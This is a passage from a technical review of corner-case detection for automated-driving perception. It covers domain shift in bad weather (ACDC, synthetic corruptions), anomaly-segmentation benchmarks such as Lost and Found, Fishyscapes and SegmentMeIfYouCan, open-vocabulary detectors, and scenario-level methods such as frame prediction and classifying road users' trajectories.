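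For domain shifts, the paper recommends training only on the original domain, measuring how far new images are from it, and testing that measure on more than one new domain. If developers instead train a detector to tell summer streets from snowy ones, the easiest difference to learn is probably that the lower half of a snowy image is white. The detector may then group a night image, whose lower half is dark, with summer, because it has learned to recognize snow instead of measuring how far an image is from the original data.

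The paper gives no experiment for this warning, but the condition-specific networks of Sakaridis and colleagues provide an indirect check. The network trained on snow had an mIoU of 70.5% on snow, 69.3% on rain and only 38.0% at night. Training on snow still helped somewhat at night, where the same design trained on Cityscapes alone scored 25.0%. Transfer also depended on direction, with the night network scoring 58.5% in fog and the fog network 40.7% at night. These networks labelled street scenes and did not detect shifts, so the results support the warning only by analogy, but they show that good performance on one new domain is weak evidence of good performance on another.

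### Synthetic corruptions and real weather

Filming and labeling real bad weather takes a lot of work. Annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours on each ACDC image, partly because they labeled it in two stages, first from the image alone and then with the help of video and a clear-weather picture of the same place. Many researchers instead use software to degrade existing images, because the original labels remain valid.

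Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones. They took many segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on Cityscapes validation images with 15 standard corruptions, including noise, blur, compression, fog, frost and snow. They used the middle of five strengths because earlier work had found the weakest too mild and the strongest too severe. They also ran the same networks on ACDC and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

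The average score over all corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the ACDC score. A network's worst score on any corruption did slightly better as a predictor. The researchers concluded that nobody needs to go out and capture images of such conditions, because synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in. That goes too far, as their own results for single conditions show:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
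|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between networks that a straight line accounts for, is 75% for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for night. The low figure for night is unsurprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. The synthetic fog is a "2D" corruption, which works on a flat image without distances, so unlike real fog it can't hide a far pedestrian more than a near one.

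The program simulates frost by laying a picture of ice over the image. On a real car, the ice would be a fault on the glass and so belong to the pixel level. Yet synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog, a domain shift, much better than synthetic fog did. Synthetic snow had the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues remark that it looks unlike real snow to a human observer, so how realistic a corruption looks is evidently a poor guide to its value as a test.

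A high correlation also means only that synthetic tests can identify which networks cope better than others. If every network lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 40 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the synthetic test would understate the loss by 30 points. Synthetic corruptions are a good way to choose between networks, at least for snow, but showing that a car can drive in fog requires testing on images of real fog.

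### ACDC scores from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tested HRNet, then one of the best segmentation networks, on ACDC, a dataset that includes images taken in real bad weather. The version trained on Cityscapes had an mIoU of 80.4% on Cityscapes but only 35.3% on the ACDC test set. When trained on ACDC's 1,600 labelled training images, HRNet scored 75.0% on the ACDC test set. A version trained on both datasets scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC.

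So training recovered about 40 of the 45 lost points, which suggests that the images still contained most of what the network needed. The comparison isn't exact, because the two test sets show different streets through different cameras, so some of the original loss may have come from the change to Swiss streets and a different camera rather than from the weather.

Training without labels for the new conditions was much less successful at the time. Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight methods that adapt a network with unlabelled images, all on a weaker design that scored 38.0% without adaptation. The best method reached 45.7%, less than the 47.1% that the same design reached after training on 100 labelled ACDC images. Labelling those images takes about 330 hours, at 3.3 hours each.

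Large pretrained backbones have since improved results on unfamiliar domains. A backbone is the main part of a vision network, which turns an image into features. Developers train large backbones on huge, general image collections. Other researchers then add a smaller part that produces the segmentation map and train it on street scenes, often without altering the backbone. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Rein++* that training only the added part already beat most earlier methods designed for unfamiliar domains. When the only labelled training data were street scenes from a video game, a network with an unaltered DINOv2 backbone averaged 65.5% on three sets of real images, while the best older method they compared averaged 55.9%.

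In *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) combined DINOv2 with CLIP, a backbone trained on images and their captions. Their method separates the features into slowly and rapidly varying parts and uses the slow part to correct for changes in weather and lighting, on the theory that these mostly affect that part. They trained on Cityscapes alone. Li and colleagues used a newer backbone, DINOv3, and also trained on the ACDC training images without their labels. Their method copies patches within an image, for example from a stretch of road that the network labels confidently to one where it is unsure, and trains the network to give the same answer after the change.

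| Network | Bad-weather images in training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, tested by Sakaridis and colleagues | None | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| HRNet, tested by Sakaridis and colleagues | ACDC with labels | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Bai and colleagues | None | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 | – |
| Li and colleagues | ACDC without labels | – | – | – | – | 75.7 |

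The figures are mIoU in per cent. Bai and colleagues may have used a different part of ACDC from the others, so small gaps between rows mean little, but the large ones are clear. A network trained without labelled street scenes in bad weather now does about as well in snow as HRNet did after training on labelled snow scenes.

Night is the exception, with Bai and colleagues' 57.9% still well below the 65.3% that HRNet reached in 2021 with labelled night images, and only half a point above the 57.4% they list for a 2024 method. Li and colleagues also suspect that their method is weaker on very dark images, where sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart. The reason may be that snow mainly changes how things look while darkness also removes information, but a shortage of night images in the backbones' training data could also explain the weaker night results.

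A higher average can also come with lower scores on individual classes. Li and colleagues' network has the highest mIoU in their own comparison, but its IoU is 90.2% for road and 77.4% for sky, while an earlier method with an mIoU of 73.8% reached 94.5% and 95.6%. The newer network makes up for this on classes such as riders and pavements. Most of the overall progress probably comes from the backbone, since the new training method added only 1.3 to 2 points to a version with the same backbone.

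Progress in object detection in real weather is harder to judge because many comparisons still use synthetic fog. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) lists a method from the same year with an AP50 of 56.2% on Foggy Cityscapes. AP50 reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are wrong, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn box is at least 50%.

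These results may not carry over to a car on the road, for two reasons. First, the methods may need too much computing power. Bai and colleagues run two large backbones on overlapping windows of 512 by 512 pixels, and a full ACDC frame would need 18 of these windows. A car has to process frames many times a second, and *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (2024) reports that robustness tends to drop significantly in compact networks. Second, bad conditions can occur together, but Sakaridis and colleagues recorded each kind of bad weather separately and by day, so ACDC has no rain at night. *BTSeg* (2023) describes a later test set, ACG, with 922 images that include such combinations, and the detection benchmark in *Bridge* has 2,494 images of rainy nights.

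Pretrained backbones also make "domain shift" harder to define. If the developers used only Cityscapes, the labelled data contains no snow, but the backbone has probably processed pictures of it. Wei and colleagues call rain, fog, night and snow underrepresented in the pretraining data, which implies that it includes some examples. If one picture in a thousand showed a snowy street, a collection of 100 million would contain 100,000 of them, a hundred times as many as ACDC has. Whether snow counts as a domain shift depends on which training data the definition refers to, a question that arose after the 2020 scheme was published.

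### Noticing a shift and measuring its harm

Snow now does less harm to segmentation networks than it did in 2021, but the shift is just as easy to detect. Among networks trained only on Cityscapes, the best mIoU on the snowy images in ACDC was 43.3% in the tests by Sakaridis and colleagues, while Bai and colleagues report 75.3%. Neither dataset has changed, so a detector that compares new images with Cityscapes would raise the same alarms as before. Slowing the car down for every alarm would have been sensible with HRNet, but many of those alarms would be unnecessary with a 2026 network.

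The opposite failure is degradation that the system does not flag. Sakaridis and colleagues examined this using pixels that annotators could not identify, or identified wrongly, until they consulted the clear-weather image and the video. Their metric, a version of IoU averaged over all possible confidence thresholds, rewards confidence maps that are low on those pixels and high on the rest.

The network DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0% on this measure when the researchers set its confidence to 100% everywhere, but only 67.8% when they used its own class scores as confidence. The class scores were therefore worse than no confidence estimate at all. Using the annotators' record of the unreadable pixels raised the result to 73.3%, and the possible gain was largest at night. The comparison may slightly understate the value of the class scores, because the measure also penalises scores that rank the pixels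 well but are too low overall, and rescaling them might help. Even so, the raw scores would have given a car poor warning of which parts of an image were unreadable.

A speck of dirt can also hide a pedestrian without triggering an alarm. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 90-degree field of view, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 60 metres away is about 27 pixels high, so a speck 30 pixels across can cover the whole figure. The speck takes up about 0.04% of the image, which is probably too little to trigger an image-wide alarm or noticeably change the mIoU over a test set.

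## Unknown objects and unusual arrangements: the object and scene levels

The object level covers single-point anomalies, which are objects of a class absent from the training data, such as a bear. The scene level covers known objects that appear in an unusual place (contextual anomalies, such as a fallen tree on the road) or in unusual numbers (collective anomalies, such as the crowd at a demonstration).

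The level of a corner case affects what annotators label. For an unknown object, such as a bear, *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* calls for pixel-level labels, which show whether a detector has outlined the whole object. For a fallen tree, annotators label only that tree and not the others that are where they should be. At a demonstration, no single person is unusual, so the label can only apply to the whole image.

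### Why a known label is unavoidable

A segmentation network first calculates a raw score z for each class at each pixel. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

probability of class c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_19))

The 19 probabilities always add up to 100%, so the highest is at least 1/19, or about 5%. The pixel always gets the class with the highest probability, so it can never be labeled "none of these".

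*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a leading network labelled as a person with high confidence. To see how this can happen, suppose a pixel on the tiger gets a raw score of 6 for person, 3 for vegetation and 0 for each of the other 17 classes. Softmax converts these scores into a 92% probability of "person". The probability would be the same if every score were eight points lower, at −2, −5 and −8, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The output can therefore look confident even if the tiger matches every class badly, as long as "person" scores a few points higher than the rest.

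A twentieth class for everything else would give the network a label for the tiger, but the network would need training examples of that class, and it isn't obvious which examples would suffice.

### From probabilities to a map of suspicious pixels

One simple way to mark unknown objects uses the entropy of the probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly they are spread. Entropy is 0 if one class has 100%, and ln 19, about 2.94, if all 19 classes are equally likely. The method has four steps:

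1. The segmentation network calculates 19 probabilities for each pixel.
2. A program calculates the entropy at each pixel.
3. It marks every pixel whose entropy is above a threshold.
4. It joins neighbouring marked pixels into regions and discards the smallest regions, which are often noise.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) applies the last two steps to many kinds of score. It discards regions smaller than 500 pixels in one of its two tests and smaller than 50 in the other. It uses the correct labels to find the threshold that best balances false alarms and misses. A car on the road has no such labels, so its developers would have to fix the threshold in advance and would probably get worse results.

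Plain entropy is weak because it flags an unknown object only when the network is uncertain. The tiger pixel in the example has an entropy of only 0.46. A pixel on the outline of an ordinary car, where the network gives "car" and "road" equal probability, has an entropy of 0.69. Any threshold low enough to flag the tiger will therefore also flag the outlines of cars.

Developers can try to fix this with auxiliary outliers, pictures of things outside the 19 classes. They keep training the network on street scenes but also train it to have the highest possible entropy on the outliers, leaving the four steps unchanged. If the training carries over to tigers, all 19 probabilities on the tiger will be close to 5% and its entropy will be close to 2.94.

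Other methods need no outliers. In one, called learned embedding density, Blum and colleagues trained a second model to estimate how common a pixel's internal features are among the training images, and treated rare features as suspicious.

Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, detected obstacles without using object classes. Their program compares images from two cameras mounted side by side. For each small patch, it tests whether a roughly level or a roughly upright surface better explains the difference between the two views, and it reports an obstacle if the upright surface fits much better. It could detect obstacles as low as 5 cm at a distance of 20 metres. The program treats a bear, a tyre and a parked car alike, which is enough for avoiding a collision but doesn't show whether the segmentation network can recognise the object. It also has trouble with low objects,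 and in one published example it missed a squared timber lying on the road.

### The benchmarks from 2016 to 2022

Lost and Found was the first public dataset devoted mainly to small hazards and lost cargo on the road. Pinggera and colleagues filmed objects such as pallets, balls and tyres on German streets and outlined them in every tenth frame. The test set contains nine objects that don't appear in the training set. The original paper gives 37 obstacle types, *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives 42, and Chan and colleagues count nine, so a dataset's reported variety depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the types.

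| Dataset | Annotated images | Objects to find | Origin of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2,104 | 37 types by the original count | Filmed on German streets |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,030 | Animals, furniture, aircraft and others | Objects pasted into Cityscapes images |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 375 | Lost and Found objects, without children and bicycles | Lost and Found, with new labels |
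| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 types, anywhere in the image | Photographs from the web |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 types, all on the road | Mostly new photographs by the researchers |
| CODA | 1,500 | 34 classes | Selected from three driving datasets |

Blum and colleagues removed the children and bicycles because Cityscapes has labels for both. They kept most of their benchmark's labels secret, as Chan and colleagues did with RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, the two datasets in SegmentMeIfYouCan.

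In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for anomalies in ordinary recordings. For the largest part of their dataset, a program removed the ground from each lidar scan, grouped the remaining points into objects and drew a box around each object in the camera image. It then discarded boxes that a segmentation network had labelled as background, such as buildings and vegetation, and boxes in which an object detector recognised a common class. This left about 10% of a million scenes, from which annotators selected 1,057.

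Ordinary detectors did very badly on CODA. Li and colleagues measured average recall, the share of labelled objects a detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for the position of the box. The best detector scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on the dataset it was trained on. Its boxes counted if they were in the right place, even with the wrong class name.

This result is less alarming than it looks, because the selection removes objects that a detector already recognises, which partly explains the low scores. In addition, most of the objects in CODA are traffic facilities such as cones and barriers. A traffic cone is an everyday object missing from many lists of classes, and a longer list would solve much of the problem. ORE, a detector designed to report objects of unseen classes as "unknown", had an average recall of only 3.4% on the classes that were new to it, while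 an ordinary detector trained on a dataset with more classes reached 9.7% on the same objects.

Li and colleagues tested the lidar program as a detector on the part of CODA that annotators had chosen without its help, and it did better than the trained detectors. At an IoU threshold of 50%, it found 44.9% of the large objects, while a standard detector found 8.3%. Like the two-camera method from 2016, it uses the shape of the surroundings to find obstacles without having to classify them.

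### The argument against sample anomalies

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* calls it "self-defeating" to train a detector on examples of unknown objects. Once developers add bears to the training data, bears are no longer unknown. The network may learn only what a bear looks like, because that is easier than learning to recognize anything unlike the objects on a normal street. It would then pass a test with bears but miss a sofa. The paper concludes that detectors for the object level should train on normal data alone.

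Blum and colleagues also worried that if the test objects were public, nobody could distinguish a detector that notices anything unfamiliar from one that has learned to recognise those objects. They kept the labels secret and planned to replace one test set every three months with a new one containing new objects from the web.

The benchmarks make it possible to check the argument, because they include methods of both kinds. Most use average precision (AP) as their main score. Precision is the share of marked pixels that really belong to an anomaly, and AP averages it over thresholds from strict to lenient. Random guessing gives an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels. This is about 0.3% in RoadObstacle21 but 14% in RoadAnomaly21, so scores from different datasets aren't comparable. Chan and colleagues report these values, in per cent:

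| Method | Trained with outliers | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | No | 28.0 | 15.7 | 30.1 |
| Image resynthesis | No | 52.3 | 37.2 | 57.1 |
| Road inpainting | No | – | 52.6 | 83.0 |
| Void classifier | Yes | 36.8 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| SynBoost | Yes | 56.4 | 70.3 | 81.8 |
| Maximised entropy | Yes | 85.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 |

Image resynthesis redraws the street from the segmentation map and compares the result with the original image. Road inpainting does something similar for patches of road, and SynBoost extends resynthesis. The void classifier is the segmentation network with a twentieth class, trained on the parts of Cityscapes images that fit none of the other 19 classes. Chan and colleagues excluded Lost and Found images in which the obstacles were people or bicycles.

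Maximised entropy came first by a wide margin on both new datasets, even though most of the test objects were unlike its training samples. This result counts against the argument that a detector finds only objects like those it was trained on. The void classifier fits that argument better, since it did worse than the plain class probability on RoadObstacle21. The unlabelled parts of Cityscapes probably resemble background clutter more than they resemble a tree stump or a stuffed toy on the road. The choice of training samples evidently matters a great deal.

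Two years earlier, however, Blum and colleagues had concluded in Fishyscapes that learning from a fixed set of outliers worked about as well as methods without outliers on most of their datasets. On the images with pasted objects, for example, the void classifier had an AP of 45.0%, and a network that estimates its own uncertainty without outliers had 48.7%. Both needed special training that also made ordinary segmentation worse, lowering the mIoU on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 70.4% for the void classifier and to 73.8% for the other network.

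The argument may still hold, because the detector may have seen some kinds of test object during training. Outliers usually come from large, general image collections. These are likely to contain animals, which are typical anomalies in RoadAnomaly21. A stricter test would remove every class in the test set from the outliers, retrain the detector and measure how far its score falls. The scores in the table don't show this.

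Training on normal data alone doesn't guarantee a general detector either. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved how they blended web objects into street images. This change affected one version of their embedding density, which is trained without outliers, more than the void classifier. The embedding density's AP fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while the void classifier's rose slightly, from 52.9% to 56.8%.

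The argument is therefore a good rule for designing tests but too strict for training. Developers can train on varied outliers, provided that they test on objects the outliers don't include. Even with such training, when a match required about half of a region to overlap, maximised entropy missed 115 of the 262 anomalous regions in RoadAnomaly21 and reported 421 regions that were mostly or entirely ordinary.

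### Results in 2025 and 2026

Scores on the older datasets have risen sharply. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists results on RoadAnomaly, the 60-image forerunner of RoadAnomaly21, where SynBoost has an AP of 41.8% and the leading method, OodDINO, has 95.2%. SynBoost's FPR95, with anomalous pixels as the positive class, is 59.7%, and OodDINO's is 2.1%.

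The list also marks methods as "training-free", but this doesn't settle the dispute about sample anomalies, because SynBoost has the mark even though Chan and colleagues record that it needs outlier data. Schmidt and colleagues provide clearer evidence. Their two networks trained without outliers reached an AP of 55.8% and 66.6% on Lost and Found in clear weather, so detectors can evidently learn a good deal from normal data. However, they note that most methods built on the newer segmentation networks still rely on outliers.

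Several recent methods add a vision-language model such as CLIP, which is trained on images together with text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that adding one raised a detector's AP from 46.0% to 69.5% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. On Fishyscapes Static, which uses pasted objects, the detector's AUROC was already close to the maximum and rose only 0.4 points, to 98.7%.

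The test data have changed much less than the methods. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still shows results on the two Fishyscapes datasets, the two from SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises the established benchmarks for covering a narrow range of conditions and proposes one with varied weather. Chan and colleagues had collected 85 further images taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because the domain shift was too large. An AP of 95% on 60 photographs is therefore a poor predictor of how well a detector would find an unknown object, such as a mattress, in a snowstorm.

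Rankings also depend on the measure. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method ranked first on the SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard for three of five measures, including FPR95, but fourth for the area under the precision-recall curve, which is essentially AP. Teams could reasonably choose different detectors depending on whether they care more about missed objects or false alarms.

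### Open vocabularies and the meaning of "unknown"

An open-vocabulary detector takes its list of classes as text. Models like CLIP turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and training makes these numbers similar when a phrase describes a picture. The detector uses these numbers to compare each region of an image with the class names a user has typed. A user can therefore add a class such as "bear" by typing its name, without needing thousands of labelled examples.

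Developers must still supply a list of class names, however. If the list contains "bear" but not "sofa", a sofa may get the closest available name, or no name at all if every match is too weak. A general phrase such as "object on the road" could help, but it would also match cars. Developers can now extend the list after training, which makes a forgotten class much easier to add, but they still have to find out which class is missing.

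CODA gives an early hint of what these models can do. Li and colleagues used CLIP to suggest a name for each object before annotators checked the labels, so CLIP could name at least some of the objects in a collection on which ordinary detectors did badly in 2022. The comparison is unequal because CLIP only had to name objects that the lidar program had already found. It didn't have to find small objects in a full street scene, which is a separate task and more urgent for a car.

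The car must also respond to the objects it recognises. *ExceptionDrive* started from 850 real driving scenes and used image-editing software to insert hazards, often producing several copies of a scene with a different hazard in each. It tested whether seven planners steered around the hazards in the resulting 3,181 cases. Four of the planners, Impromptu VLA, OmniDrive, AutoVLA and LightEMMA, build on vision-language models. Their planned paths entered the hazard region in 78.9% to 83.4% of the cases. ST-P3, a 2022 planner without a language model, did so in 78.1%. These figures don't measure recognition directly, since a planner may identify a hazard and still choose a bad path, but they give no sign that a wide vocabulary is enough to avoid hazards.

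The same researchers gave a vision-language model their list of risk definitions and had it write a short record of any hazard in a scene. These records helped a second model choose a suitable strategy, such as slowing down or stopping. A written taxonomy still seems useful even for a model that can already name most of the things in it.

Pretraining on web images makes "unknown" as ambiguous as "domain shift". Cityscapes has no label for bears, so a bear is unknown in the sense that none of a network's 19 outputs corresponds to it. But the network's backbone has almost certainly been pretrained on pictures of bears, and its features may separate a bear from a person very well. This was true to some extent even before CLIP, since almost all the detectors in the CODA experiments started from a backbone trained on ImageNet, a general collection with many labelled animals. The description "trained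 on normal data" applied only to their last stage of training.

For a driving system with a fixed list of labels, the labels used in that last stage are the sensible reference because they determine what the planner can receive. A bear that the backbone represents perfectly is still a danger if the output has to be "person" or "vegetation". Schmidt and colleagues similarly define a "semantic corner case" as content that the training labels don't cover. This reference no longer works with an open vocabulary, since there may be no fixed set of labels. Only tests can then show whether the system reliably finds the object and gives it a name that leads to the right behaviour.

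Chan and colleagues collected the photographs in RoadAnomaly21 from the web, so a model trained on web data may have seen the same pictures, as well as the same kinds of animal. Keeping the labels secret doesn't prevent this. A model is less likely to have seen the pictures in RoadObstacle21, because the researchers took most of them themselves, but the objects in them, such as sleighs and stuffed toys, are common online. To test a model on objects it has never seen, researchers would need to use objects newer than its training data or build new ones for the test.

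### Data for the scene level

The established benchmarks contain few contextual anomalies, partly because their creators removed some. A bicycle lying on the road is a known object in an unusual place, and Lost and Found labeled bicycles as hazards. Blum and colleagues removed them because they wanted objects outside the Cityscapes classes. The obstacle task in SegmentMeIfYouCan covers both known and unknown objects on the road, but Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that count as unknown. In CODA, fewer than 10% of the objects belong to common classes, and many of those are unusual in appearance rather than location.

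*ExceptionDrive* comes closer, since about 630 of its edited cases show a blocked lane and every hazard has a marked position on the road. It also shows why position matters. The same vehicle may require a car to stop if it blocks the lane, give way if it stands in a junction, or drive around it if there is room. The label "vehicle" alone does not distinguish these cases. However, the images are synthetic and the benchmark grades the planned path, so a detector of misplaced objects would still need a separate test.

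None of these datasets labels images as having an unusual number of objects. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* suggests counting the people or vehicles in each image, and developers could create such labels from ordinary data by choosing a threshold for these counts. If they mark the top 1% of counts, a collection of 3,000 images will contain about 30 collective anomalies, even if nothing unusual happened during recording. The threshold would also be very different for a quiet suburb and a busy shopping street. Counts are least reliable for dense crowds, which the labels are meant to identify, because people hide one another.

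### The traffic jam

The 2021 paper gives a rush-hour traffic jam as an example of a collective anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues cite BMW and Daimler systems built for traffic jams as counterexamples. These systems have Level 3 automation, which means the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver must take over when asked. Automation levels are unrelated to the taxonomy's five levels. Jams are the normal case for these systems, and an open road is outside their operational design domain.

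This shows that the example is badly chosen, but it doesn't refute the category. Developers of a system for driving in traffic jams will have recorded plenty of jams, so by the definition a jam isn't an anomaly for their system, just as a kangaroo isn't an unknown object for a network trained in Australia. The definition depends on the system's own training data, so using the table of examples as a checklist will give the wrong answer.

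Another problem is that all the paper's examples of collective anomalies involve too many objects. Suppose the training images for a system that drives in traffic jams usually show about 15 vehicles. An image with only one vehicle is then unusual, and it matters because the jam has probably cleared and the driver may soon have to take over. A detector that only flags object counts above an upper threshold would miss this. It would also need a lower threshold, or a comparison with the whole range of counts in the training data.

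The number of objects may also be the wrong thing to measure. A traffic jam on a ring road is routine at six in the evening, but at three in the morning it suggests an accident ahead. Both images could contain the same number of cars, so a detector would need the time and place to tell them apart.

### When location makes no difference

Schmidt and colleagues argue that a contextual anomaly, meaning a known object in an odd place, behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location, and isn't a corner case if the model ignores location.

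A network that relies on location may have learned that vegetation appears at the sides of the image and road in the lower middle, so it could label part of a fallen trunk as road. A network that relies only on shape and texture would label the trunk as vegetation wherever it lay. The network in Breitenstein and colleagues' 2023 experiment lost only four points of mIoU on contextual anomalies, which suggests that it relied little on location, but three images are too few to be sure.

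If the network labels the trunk correctly, the segmentation no longer shows an anomaly, but the tree is still on the road. Whether the car stops depends on how the next part of the system handles a region labelled as vegetation. The program behind CODA discards any object that largely overlaps with vegetation in the segmentation map, on the assumption that plants are background. It would therefore discard the fallen tree if the network labelled it correctly, but might keep it if the network labelled it as a truck. The detector that Bolte and colleagues built in 2019 has a similar weakness, because it ignores every pixel outside its eight classes of mobile objects.

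So a contextual anomaly is still a problem for a model that ignores location. The difficulty shifts from identifying the object to working out what its position means for the car. The category is still useful as a reminder to test this second step, which a segmentation score can't measure.

The obstacle task in SegmentMeIfYouCan is simpler because it counts everything visibly surrounded by drivable road as an obstacle, regardless of its class or how often it occurs. This covers the bear and a branch in the middle of the lane, whether or not either is unusual. The definition works less well for a tree that reaches from one verge to the other, because the trunk joins the vegetation on both sides and road no longer surrounds it. To recognise that tree as an obstacle, the system also needs information about where the road should continue, for example from a map or earlier frames.

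## Danger and novelty over time: the scenario level

The scenario level covers corner cases that only a series of frames can show. Its three types differ in whether the training data contain similar events and whether the event could lead to a collision.

| | Similar events in the training data | No similar events in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| A collision is possible | Risky scenario: the car overtakes a cyclist on a street with no cycle lane | Anomalous scenario: a person steps out from behind a parked trailer |
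| No added danger | Ordinary driving | Novel scenario: the car joins a motorway for the first time |

The scheme has no name for the bottom left cell because familiar, harmless events aren't corner cases. Nearly all recorded driving belongs there.

Deciding whether a scenario is dangerous and whether it is new requires a threshold for each, but *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* gives neither. Almost any moment in traffic could lead to a collision if somebody swerves. One of the paper's risky scenarios is two cars passing each other in a narrow street, which is common in old towns. Similarity to the training data is just as loosely defined. If the data show cars overtaking cyclists on wide roads in daylight, an annotator could call the same manoeuvre on a narrow road at dusk either known or new.

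The motorway example also seems to be in the wrong cell and would make more sense as an anomalous scenario. The paper calls a first motorway entry harmless, but the car has to merge into a gap in fast traffic, and a system that has never done this could easily misjudge it.

Collecting more data can turn an anomalous scenario into a risky one, but it doesn't remove the danger. A person who steps out from behind a trailer is just as close to the car no matter how many recordings of similar scenarios the developers have.

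### Measuring surprise frame by frame

The detector that Bolte and colleagues built in 2019 works in five steps:

1. A prediction network receives several consecutive frames and generates the frame that should come next.
2. A program blurs the forecast and the real frame, then subtracts one from the other. Without the blur, finely textured areas cause large errors even in ordinary traffic.
3. A segmentation network labels the real frame, and the program sets the error to zero at every pixel outside the eight classes of mobile objects.
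4. The program squares the remaining errors, weights each by its position in the image and adds them up. The weight falls from 1 in the bottom row to 0 in the top row, on the assumption that objects lower in the image are closer.
5. The program rescales the sum to a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

The last two steps use these formulas:

raw score = Σ e² × (1 − h/(H − 1))

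score = (raw score − lowest raw score) / (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

Here e is the error at a pixel, h is the pixel's row counted from the bottom, starting at 0, and H is the number of rows. The prediction network works on greyscale images with 256 rows. An error of 40 grey levels at a pixel on a pedestrian adds 1,224 to the raw score in row 60, but only 659 in row 150.

If the lowest and highest raw scores come from the video under analysis, its most surprising frame always scores 1, even if nothing unusual happened. This matters little when engineers only want the oddest moments of a long recording. In a moving car, it would cause false alarms, so developers would do better to take the limits from validation data, an option Bolte and colleagues mention.

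The researchers used three demonstration videos from Cityscapes. They trained two prediction networks on two of the videos, tested them on the third, and repeated this for each combination. An autoencoder, which compresses the frames and generates the forecast from the compressed version, had a mean squared error of 210. PredNet, an existing network, had an error of 319, although its forecasts scored better on a measure of visible structure. The researchers chose the autoencoder for the detector. These figures measure only image forecasting, which is the first step of the method.

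Bolte and colleagues plotted the whole detector's score over one video and marked three situations with medium to high values. The score was highest when a woman suddenly crossed the road on a bend. In another situation, the car in front turned right while the driver of the camera car steered left to pass it. The third was a nearby oncoming car that the system could not predict, which may have been a false alarm. The score can evidently rise at the right moment, but without labelled corner cases the rate of false alarms is unknown.

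Another limitation is that forecast error measures surprise, not danger. A good prediction network would forecast a familiar overtaking manoeuvre accurately, so the cyclist would get a low score however narrow the gap. Only the weighting by image row relates to danger, and it is crude because a large nearby truck with small errors all over it can outweigh a pedestrian.

The score also rises too late, because the person behind the trailer adds nothing to it until they are visible, and by then the car should already be braking.

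### Sorting trajectories by cause

*Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker et al., 2022) classifies trajectories instead of images. A trajectory is a road user's path, recorded as a series of positions and orientations. The paper defines a trajectory corner case as a highly relevant trajectory that is usually also very rare and anomalous. Relevance depends on the task. In the paper's example, a pedestrian stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. Her trajectory is a corner case for training a model that predicts how pedestrians move, wherever the nearest car is, but for safe driving it is a corner case only when a car is close.

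Despite the title, the categories aren't grouped by space, time and interaction. They come from a table with ten rows for the cause of the corner case and four columns for the data needed to recognise it. Seven rows have a separate entry in each column and three have a single entry, which makes 31 categories. These are three of the rows:

| Cause | Own trajectory | Own trajectory and other road users | Own trajectory and surroundings | All three |
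|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Emergency braking after a driver fails to notice the car ahead slowing | Near collision with overlooked crossing traffic | Driving the wrong way down a one-way street after missing a sign | Taking another driver's right of way after missing a sign |
| Goals and risk tolerance | Full-throttle start | Tailgating | Cutting a corner | Deliberately taking the right of way |
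| Environment | Crash into a fallen tree | Near collision after skidding on ice | Leaving the road after aquaplaning | Taking the right of way because something blocks the view |

The other rows cover decision making, execution (turning a decision into steering and braking), the body or vehicle, limited attention or computing power, knowledge, errors in recording the trajectory, and errors in stored data such as maps. "Own" refers to the road user who caused the corner case, whether a human driver, a pedestrian or an automated car.

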